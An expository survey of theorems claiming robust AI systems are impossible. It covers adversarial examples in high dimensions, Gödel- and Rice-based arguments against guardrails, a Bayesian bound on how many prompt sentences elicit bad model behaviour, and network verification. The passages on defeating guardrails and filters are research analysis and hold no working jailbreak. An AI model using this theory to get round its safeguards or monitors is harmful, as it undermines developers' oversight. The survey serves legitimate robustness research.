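Even when many rules fit the training data, one of them might be robust. In 2018 and 2019, several groups published theorems suggesting that no robust rule exists for inputs with thousands of dimensions, such as images, if those inputs spread widely through the space of possible inputs. Under that assumption, if a classifier makes even a small share of errors, almost every input is a tiny step away from a misclassified one. The mathematics is sound and would establish the strongest of the four impossibility claims if the assumption held, but there is now fairly strong evidence that it doesn't hold for natural images.

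### How distances shrink in high dimensions

The theorems rely on an effect called concentration of measure. The simplest example is a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the set of points whose $n$ coordinates have squares that add up to 1. Each square is $1/n$ on average, so a typical coordinate, such as a point's height above or below the equator, has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. On an ordinary globe, where $n=3$, that is 0.58, and many places are far from the equator. With $n=3072$, as for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it is 0.018, and nearly the whole sphere lies within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever equator you pick.

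Now suppose that some set of points covers half the sphere, such as everything north of the equator. Almost every point in the other half is then a short step from the set. The set doesn't have to be a neat hemisphere, because an isoperimetric inequality shows that the hemisphere is the worst case: any other set that covers half the sphere has at least as many points within a given distance of it. So the share of points farther than $e$ from the set is at most about

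$$\exp(-n e^2/2).$$

For $e=0.1$ and $n=3072$, this is about 2 in 10 million. For the same $e$ and $n=20$ it is about 0.9, which is almost no constraint. (The true share for a hemisphere in 20 dimensions is about a third.)

To apply this to a classifier, let the set be the inputs it gets wrong. A useful classifier errs on far fewer than half of its inputs, but making the set smaller adds only a little to the distance. At $n=3072$, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 0.042 above the equator, so a step of about 0.15 is enough to reach an error from almost anywhere. For comparison, two random points are about 1.41 apart.

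*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved a version of this for any model. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve below which a share $p$ of the curve lies. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33. Doubling it to 4.65, which doubles the bound on the distance, requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 2 in a million.

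They also trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The misclassified points lay exactly on the sphere, so they were the same kind of input as the training data. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

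But a classifier can solve this task robustly by measuring a point's distance from the centre. A simple network with units that square their inputs learned to do this perfectly from 50 million points. When trained on only one million points, the same network had an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$, yet 325 of its 500 key parameters were wrong and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. It links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above $\sqrt2$, which connects nearly all the points on the inner sphere and leaves those on the outer one isolated. These results are consistent with Gilmer's theorem, which applies only to classifiers that make errors. On this task, a classifier has to be almost perfectly accurate to be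 robust.

### From spheres to images

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody generalised the result in 2018 to any distribution of inputs. As restated in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), their theorem is that a classifier with error rate $\alpha$ has an error within a distance $\epsilon$ of at least a share $h(\alpha,\epsilon)$ of inputs. Here $h(\alpha,\epsilon)$ is the lowest probability that any region of inputs with probability at least $\alpha$ has after it is enlarged by $\epsilon$. The theorem is true almost by definition, because the inputs the classifier gets wrong are one such region. The important question is how large $h$ is, which depends on the distribution.

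One reason to expect a large $h$ for images is that a smooth process might generate them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that each image is $g(z)$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a bell curve and $g$ turns them into pixels, as some image-generating networks do. Suppose $g$ never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, and no class covers more than half of the images. Then for any classifier, the share of images within a distance $\eta$ of a change of answer is at least

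$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

A change of size $2L$ is enough to alter the classifier's output for more than 80% of images. After suitable scaling, a typical image has a size of about $\sqrt d$, so with $L=1$ the change is a fifth of the image's size when $d=100$ and a fiftieth when $d=10{,}000$. The theorem would apply to human vision too, so either small changes can also fool people or natural images don't come from a smooth generator with very large $d$.

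The changes considered so far stay on the surface where the data lie, which is the sphere or the set of images that $g$ can produce. A real attacker can also leave that surface, for instance by adding pixel noise that no camera would record. The theorems still hold, because extra freedom only makes attacks easier, but a classifier can be much more fragile than they imply. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that on a quarter of images, a change of at most 10% of the image's size must fool any classifier. An ordinary network failed at about 0.6% when the changes had to stay on the surface, and at 0.02% when they could leave it. Adversarial training raised the second figure to 0.2%, still fifty times below the theoretical limit. Much of the off-surface weakness is avoidable in principle, because a classifier that first replaces every input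 with the nearest image that $g$ can produce can withstand arbitrary changes at least half as large as the on-surface changes it withstands.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without the generator. They treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and put a condition on density instead. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that class $c$ has anywhere, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1. Assume also that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class $c$. Then, with probability at least

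$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

the classifier either gets a random image from class $c$ wrong or puts some input within a distance $\epsilon$ of it in another class. (This is the corrected formula from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, who found a misprint in the original.)

The proof is similar to the argument for the sphere. The inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality for cubes, the points farther than $\epsilon$ from all of those inputs have total volume at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$. An input from class $c$ is safe only if it is one of these points, and the probability of that is at most their volume times $U_c$.

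For a class spread evenly over a cube with 3,072 dimensions, a step of $\epsilon=2$ leaves at most 3 images in 10 million safe, while two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart. If the class instead fills only a smaller cube, in which each pixel value covers half of its range, the volume is $2^{-3072}$ and $U_c$ is $2^{3072}$. The bound then stays below zero until $\epsilon$ reaches about 26, which is more than the distance between two random points, so a fairly mild restriction on each pixel makes the theorem useless.

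The theorem covers even perfect classifiers, but the adversarial examples it guarantees for them aren't mistakes. If classes filled the cube, almost every image of a cat would be close to an image that truly isn't a cat, and a perfect classifier would be right to change its answer. Gilmer and Mahloujifar count only inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Much of the research on adversarial examples also limits the change to each pixel value, often to 8/255 of its range, rather than the total distance. Under that limit, the bound above is negative even for a class spread evenly over the cube, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

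Shafahi and colleagues don't think high dimension is itself the main cause of fragility. Enlarging the handwritten digits of MNIST by turning every pixel into a block of four identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but they prove that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the size of the images. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

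### Are natural images spread out enough?

Mahloujifar and colleagues searched real image collections for a region that contains a given share of the images but gains as few as possible when enlarged. For changes limited per pixel, their method covers the dense clusters of images with boxes and uses everything outside the boxes as the region. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, one region grew from 5.94% of the test images to only 18.13%. Under the strong concentration that the theorems assume, it would have grown to include nearly all of them.

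They then compared this with a leading adversarially trained network of the time, which misclassified 12.70% of ordinary test images and 52.96% under attack. A region of similar size, 14.22%, grew to only 29.21%, so concentration seems to explain at most about half of the network's failures. On MNIST it explained most of them, since the network failed on 10.70% of images under attack and the best region grew to 8.28%. However, Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether any learning algorithm could produce a classifier whose errors form such a region.

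Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose a classifier withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ on all but a share $\delta$ of inputs. They proved that at least one class must place at least $1-\delta$ of its probability in a region with volume at most $Ce^{-n\epsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", but the term "localised", used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, avoids confusion with concentration of measure, which is a nearly opposite property.

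The proof uses the fact that a robust classifier needs a safety margin inside the boundary of each class, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is in that margin. For example, shrinking a ball in 3,072 dimensions from radius 1 to radius 0.9 leaves only about $10^{-141}$ of its volume. The correctly classified images that are safe from attack must all lie in the small part of the region that the margin doesn't cover.

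Localisation alone isn't enough for robustness, because two classes could share the same small region. But Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if every class is localised and places little probability near the regions of the others. The classifier extends each region by $\epsilon$ and labels everything inside it as that class. In one of their examples, a class lies within 0.1 of a point $P$ on the sphere, with its distances from $P$ spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class fills the rest of the sphere. A single flat cut separates the two. In any number of dimensions, a step of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class's points as far as the cut. Shafahi's bound is useless here because the density near $P$ is unbounded. The general theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to learn one.

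In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localised, using photos of vegetable seeds, photos of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For each class, they drew a box around all the images, aligned with the main directions in which the images vary, and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For the seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, and it rose similarly in the other collections. At $\lambda=0.80$, Shafahi's bound stays below zero until the average squared change per pixel value reaches about 0.25, equivalent to changing a typical value by half its range. The successful attacks in their experiments typically needed average squared changes between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$.

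The obvious weakness of this measurement is that most classes had only a few hundred original images, too few to estimate a volume in thousands of dimensions. The team added flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies until each class had at least 30,000 images, but such copies vary less than new photos would, which probably makes the boxes too small. Still, $\lambda$ would have to be overestimated by a factor of more than 2,000 for Shafahi's bound to apply to attacks of this size, so the conclusion seems safe. The team didn't test whether the classes are far enough apart, which they consider intractable to check for real images. Their result therefore removes an argument against robust classifiers but doesn't prove that such classifiers exist.

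Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution rose. The team trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training and defence methods, four resolutions and the three collections. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the average squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. That change fell about sixfold for the food pictures and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures as resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels.

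They don't identify the cause, but it can't be a limit on all classifiers. A classifier could shrink a large image to 64 by 64 pixels by averaging neighbouring pixels, then use the small network. Averaging never increases the average squared change per pixel, so this classifier would be at least as hard to fool as the small network.

### A fault in the networks

If the data don't force classifiers to be fragile, the cause may lie in the networks themselves. Some fragility is present before training starts. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) applies an isoperimetric inequality to a network's random initial weights instead of to the data. For any fixed input, there is very probably a small change that flips the sign of the network's output, and the relative size of that change shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. In a fully connected network, $d$ is the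 number of inputs. With $d=3072$ and a suitable type of unit, the probability that a change of 18% of the input's size can flip the sign is at least 91%. The guarantee is much weaker for a convolutional network that processes colour photos, where $d$ is the number of values at each position, which is three. The theorem also doesn't apply to trained networks, because training changes the weights.

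Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that trained networks accept far too many images as, say, cats. For each class, they estimate the number of dimensions of a network's "perceptual manifold", the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise, adjust it step by step to raise the network's confidence until it passes 90%, and repeat this up to a million times. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ now stands for the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction, the ratio is

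$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals $k$ when the samples vary equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the rest. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in a high-dimensional set. With limited samples, this second measure gives only a lower bound for the networks.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photos of a class. The second measure was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photos. The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with about 20 uses one number from each measure. On ImageNet, where images have 150,528 values, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for photos. CLIP, a model that matches images to text,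 gave similar results, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

To show how high dimension could cause fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model the set as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a cube with $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each of these contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the remaining gap if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point in the other directions. With $D=3072$, the first term is about 509 for $d=20$ but only 2 for $d=3060$. Overall, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional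 ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. That illustrates the trend but doesn't account for real attacks, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3.

The dimension figures are also less direct than they look. A network's confidence varies continuously, so an image classified with over 90% confidence stays over 90% under any small enough change. The set of such images therefore strictly has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, including a robust one. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on where they start. If a tiny change makes a fragile network classify a noise image as a cat, the samples are still almost pure noise, and a million images of pure noise would also have a participation ratio of about 3,060. For a fragile network, the measurement therefore adds little to the fact that small changes fool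 it.

Real photos also don't include every image that people would accept as a cat. A photo of a cat with a faint speck on any pixel is still a photo of a cat, so the set of images that people would confidently call cats has far more than 20 dimensions too. The samples are better evidence that networks and people differ. The samples for nearly all the networks look like noise, so those networks confidently accept as cats a huge number of images that no person would.

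Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to above 70%. The networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and these sets were farther from random noise as their dimension fell. When they started from real photos instead of noise for one class, the distances followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, and only some of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as horses, dogs and deer, gave samples that people could recognise. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trend. One of the 18 networks fails under attack on 29% of images, compared with 53% for the network that Mahloujifar and colleagues examined, so much of that earlier failure rate was avoidable.

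The hypothesis would have failed this test if the robust networks' sets had been as high-dimensional as the fragile networks' sets. But the correlation doesn't show that lowering the dimension makes a network robust. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks to have low-dimensional sets, and most were trained adversarially, which might lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. Robustness could also lower the measured dimension, because the sampling procedure has to alter the noise more before a robust network's confidence reaches 90%, which probably makes the samples more structured and reduces the participation ratio.

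Salvatore and colleagues also make the stronger claim that networks can't become robust unless their sets become about as low-dimensional as natural images. Evidence from eighteen existing networks can't establish that, and a single robust network with a high-dimensional set would refute it. Training networks directly for low dimension and then attacking them would be more informative. Whether lower dimension causes robustness or robustness causes lower dimension, the participation ratio has already fallen from about 3,060 to about 250 on images of the same size, so the number of pixels doesn't determine it.

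## Do theorems of logic and computation rule out robust systems?

The theorems about high-dimensional geometry assume that inputs are spread widely, and natural images probably aren't spread widely enough. Other impossibility arguments don't make this assumption and rely instead on results from logic and computer science about what any program can prove, decide or compute. Most of the mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that robust systems can't exist. Some of it shows that training may fail to find them, or that no general method can check whether a system is robust.

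### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and classifiers that keep a language model from answering harmful requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), by a scientist at the agency, adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel's 1931 theorem shows that any consistent set of basic rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Chaitin's version is about the length of computer programs.

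The proof starts with a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts. For a fixed number $n$ and a blocked prompt $x$, let $T$ be the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so $T$ is true for all but finitely many blocked prompts.

A program can search through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first $x$ for which a checker accepts a proof of $T$. Only the number $n$ varies in this program, and writing it takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. If it output a prompt, that prompt would have a 10,020-bit program and a proof that it needs more than a million bits. So a sound checker never accepts a proof of $T$ for any blocked prompt, even though $T$ is true for nearly all of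 them.

Vassilev's proof shows that some true statements about blocked prompts are unprovable, but those statements concern the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt. A guardrail doesn't need that information. The proof also doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because every $x$ in it is by definition a prompt that the policy blocks.

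A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. The theorem applies to this single finite rule, since it blocks infinitely many prompts and no checker can prove $T$ for them, yet no prompt gets past it. The same is true of a system that answers a fixed list of a thousand harmless questions and refuses everything else.

Perhaps the conclusion is still true of every system useful enough to sell. Even then, saying that every set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt is much weaker than saying that a single prompt defeats every set. If only the weaker claim is true, developers can block each successful prompt once they know about it, and attackers then have to find another. Vassilev's own advice to keep updating guardrails makes sense only if the stronger claim is false.

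Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A perfect filter then exists in principle, as a table with the right decision for each prompt. Nobody could write this table, but because of its size rather than incompleteness. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of just 100 tokens. Vassilev's separate proof for prompts of limited length again concerns the length of programs. When short programs can output every blocked prompt, $T$ is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to accept a false statement as confirming the theorem.

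The theorem also doesn't show how hard it is to find a successful prompt, and Vassilev points out that it gives attackers no method for finding one. He recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

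This is sensible advice, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) gives it some theoretical support by showing that robustness can be possible against an attacker with limited computing power even where an attacker with unlimited computing power would always win. Finding out whether today's safeguards are hard enough to break requires measuring the resources that attacks take.

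### A limit on guardrails that does hold

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a more careful result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*: for a model that can output any finite string, a guard that blocks every output violating a policy and passes all others exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can always work out, in finite time, whether a given output violates it. For example, a ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would erase the user's files when run is not, because no method can predict what every program will do.

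If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, an engineer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard can still block every forbidden output, for example by blocking everything, but it must then also block infinitely many permitted ones. So the theorem rules out a guard that blocks every forbidden output and allows every permitted one.

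Infinitely many mistakes may still be extremely rare. For example, all the mistakes could involve outputs longer than a million characters, which a model might almost never produce. Amer and colleagues say that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error. They also identify cases where perfect enforcement is possible. One is a limit on output length. Another is any ban on a definite list of actions, if a monitor checks each action of a running program and can stop the program. The monitor only has to detect a forbidden action when the program is about to take it.

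### Long prompts and unlikely behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that the model itself is the problem. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts and write it as a mixture,

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+ ,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model sees any prompt. Training for good behaviour lowers $\alpha$. A prompt then changes the weights in the way that evidence changes odds under Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

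$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)} .$$

Suppose that a typical sentence from the ill-behaved component is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely under $\mathbb{P}_-$ as under $\mathbb{P}_+$. Then each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, and enough of them will outweigh any positive $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a successful prompt with

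$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4\Big)$$

sentences. Successful here means that the model's average score, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), falls below $\gamma+\epsilon$, where $\gamma$ is a negative number that the ill-behaved component's average score never exceeds, whatever the prompt.

Since the length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, making the bad behaviour rarer helps very little. From experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, the team estimated that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 4.3 sentences if $\alpha$ is $e^{-18}$ (about 1 in 66 million) and 6.7 if $\alpha$ is $e^{-30}$ (about 1 in 11 trillion). Making the behaviour about 160,000 times rarer adds 2.4 sentences. To raise the figure to 1,000 sentences, training would have to reduce $\alpha$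 to about $10^{-2170}$. Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best one adds only 1.4 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training could even make matters worse. They found that $\beta$ was about five times higher in a model trained with human feedback than in the same model before that training. Ignoring the two smaller terms, a fivefold rise in $\beta$ cancels the benefit of lowering $\alpha$ from $e^{-6}$ to $e^{-30}$.

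The argument depends heavily on the assumption that some component of the mixture has positive weight and stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt. This is a strong assumption, whereas writing a model as a mixture is not, since any distribution over texts can be split in many ways.

A behaviour can have a positive probability even if no prompt can reliably bring it out. For example, a model might write a bad sentence with probability one in a billion, whatever came before, so no prompt raises that chance. Such a model also has no ill-behaved component of the required kind. A component that wrote bad sentences at least half the time would write ten in a row with probability at least 1 in 1,024, whereas the whole model does so with probability $10^{-90}$. The component's weight could then be at most about $10^{-87}$, and this limit falls towards zero for longer runs.

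There is decent evidence that a real model from 2023 behaved somewhat like the mixture rather than this memoryless model, at least for mild traits such as disagreeableness. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a model's components, so they trained a version of Llama 2 13B chat to show a negative trait and used it as a stand-in for $\mathbb{P}_-$. When they gave the ordinary chat model prompts written by the stand-in, the chat model's behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences, close to the three their fitted values predicted. The experiment doesn't show that every training method must leave an ill-behaved component in the model. The theorem also covers only the model, so a monitor that blocks harmful actions could still make the whole system safe.

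### Rice's theorem and arbitrary programs

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Given any program and input, one can write a new program that runs the old one on that input and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when the old one stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

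*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and argues that an AI system can't be both fully general and verifiably safe.

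But Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is obviously harmless. Engineers can choose to build only the kinds of programs that they know how to check. Melo and colleagues draw roughly this lesson, and recommend architectures that guarantee alignment by design and always halt, instead of attempts to check arbitrary models afterwards.

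Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, though possibly intractable, but objects that a system that rewrites itself may soon be a different system. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, in general, whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. This result, too, concerns arbitrary systems and changes. A particular system could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a system is no longer fully general. That may be right, but then the conclusion depends on a demanding definition of generality.

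Rice's theorem matters more when an AI agent writes programs and a checker has to decide whether to run them, because the agent could write almost any program. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which was still unknown when the paper appeared in November 2026.

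A time limit makes the question decidable, because one can run the program until the limit and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any verdict that arrives well before the limit would be wrong. However, such programs are rare unless someone deliberately writes them. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, short tests were usually enough. A gatekeeper that can't predict what a program will do can still run it in isolation and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it.

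### Checking one network

A trained network is much simpler than an arbitrary program. An image classifier does a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, then stops. Language models are more complicated because their inputs vary in length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. This version classifies texts instead of writing them. They proved that if the texts can be arbitrarily long and the arithmetic is precise enough, no algorithm can decide in general whether some text produces a given output. The problem is decidable if the length is limited, or if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does.

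Decidable problems can still be very hard. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a specified range makes such a network produce an output in a specified range. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds a suitable input quickly in every case.

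The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the standard puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has the form "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let $q_1,q_2,q_3$ be the values of the three parts of a condition. A single ReLU unit is enough to compute

$$y=1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

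which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. If the network adds up $y$ over all $m$ conditions, its output can reach $m$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly answered every question about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. Proving that no bad input exists is the mirror image of this problem, which is why certifying the absence of adversarial examples is coNP-complete.

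Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 prototype networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, and every unit can be on or off, so a naive method might have to check $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) cases. Their method could skip most of these, and they used it to prove several properties, including that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. The proof covers every input in the stated range, including inputs that never occurred in training.

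The aircraft networks were tiny, though, and the properties were simple inequalities about distances, angles and speeds. Language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has defined "harmful text" as a set of inequalities. For these models, the lack of an exact specification may be as large an obstacle as computing time. Certificates that cover only a small region around one input avoid part of the difficulty.

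### Robust networks that training doesn't reach

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves that training can produce unstable networks even when stable and accurate ones exist. The construction resembles the red-pixel example. In a simplified version, each input has a position and a marker. The positions are 1/1.5, 1/2.5, 1/3.5 and so on, and the correct labels alternate between 0 and 1 along this sequence. The marker is 0 when the label is 0, and a tiny number $\delta$ when the label is 1.

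A small network can get every label right by dividing the marker by $\delta$, but then a change of size $\delta$ flips its answers. A stable network has to use the position, so its output must keep rising and falling as the position changes. The output of a ReLU network of a given size can change direction only a limited number of times. Once the data contain enough alternations, any network of that size that fits them must rely on the marker. Adversarial training can't fix this, because only a larger network can be both accurate and stable.

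The theorem applies only when there are a lot of data for the size of the network. With $N_i$ units in hidden layer $i$, the number of training and validation examples must be at least a constant times

$$\big[(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}.$$

For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each, this is about $10^{45}$ examples, ignoring the constant. No dataset is anywhere near that large, so the theorem doesn't explain why ordinary deep networks are fragile. But it shows that a fixed architecture can't stay both accurate and stable on such a task as the data grow without limit. Bastounis and colleagues say their result requires a change of method but doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

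They also prove that some training sets have a network that fits them almost perfectly, yet no algorithm can compute its outputs with a better than even chance of success on every such set. The algorithm in this theorem can read any finite number of digits of each input, but never all of them, so it can't distinguish a marker of exactly zero from one too small to show up in the digits it has read. Digital images store each pixel value exactly, so this obstacle doesn't arise for them.

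Bubeck and colleagues describe a learning task in which the obstacle to robustness is computing time. The inputs look like random noise from a bell curve in almost every direction. In a small set of hidden directions, the two classes are far apart, so a classifier that used those directions could withstand large changes to its inputs. But even in those directions, each class matches the bell curve's average, its variance and many of its finer statistics. Even extremely precise statistical summaries therefore reveal almost nothing about where the hidden directions are, so an algorithm that works from such summaries needs exponentially many of them.

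This task is probably hard for all algorithms, although Bubeck and colleagues proved this only for those that use statistical summaries. Their proof doesn't cover some methods, such as labelling an input by its nearest neighbour among the training examples, but they expect those to fail too. The only problems known to be this hard for statistical algorithms but easy for others involve solving linear equations in a special kind of arithmetic, and this task isn't of that type.

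It is much less clear that ordinary images hide their robust features in this way. Better methods have already prevented many of the failures that defences had in 2018, so a computational barrier can't have caused all of them. The remaining failures could mean that such a barrier exists, or just that researchers haven't found the right algorithm.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about guardrails. Under cryptographic assumptions, some models have no reliable prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself. However, the models constructed in the proof are contrived.

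### Which of the four claims the theorems support

| Claim | Results that bear on it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| No robust system exists | Wolf and colleagues | The model has a component that stays ill-behaved after every prompt |
| | Amer and colleagues | The guard must never err in either direction, outputs have no length limit, and the policy is undecidable |
| | Ball and colleagues | The filter must be much faster than the model |
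| The data don't single it out | None of these theorems | |
| No feasible training finds it | Bastounis and colleagues | The network stays the same size as the data grow |
| | Bubeck and colleagues | The algorithm uses only statistical summaries, on an artificial task |
| Nobody can verify it | Rice's theorem, Pérez-Acle, Gumbau Mezquita | One method must handle arbitrary programs |
| | Katz and colleagues, Sälzer and colleagues | One method must handle the worst-case network quickly |

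Vassilev's theorem belongs in none of these rows. A system that refuses everything satisfies the theorem and is still robust, so the theorem does not support the claim that no robust system exists, though Vassilev says it does. The results listed under that claim rule out only particular kinds of system. A designer can try to avoid the condition each result depends on, for example by monitoring actions instead of judging text, or by using a filter as powerful as the model.

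The theorems limit verification most, since no general method can check every program, and probably none can quickly check every network. But engineers need to verify only the system they plan to use, and they can choose a design that is easier to check. Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 units. None of these theorems settles whether a system as capable as today's language models could also be simple enough to check.

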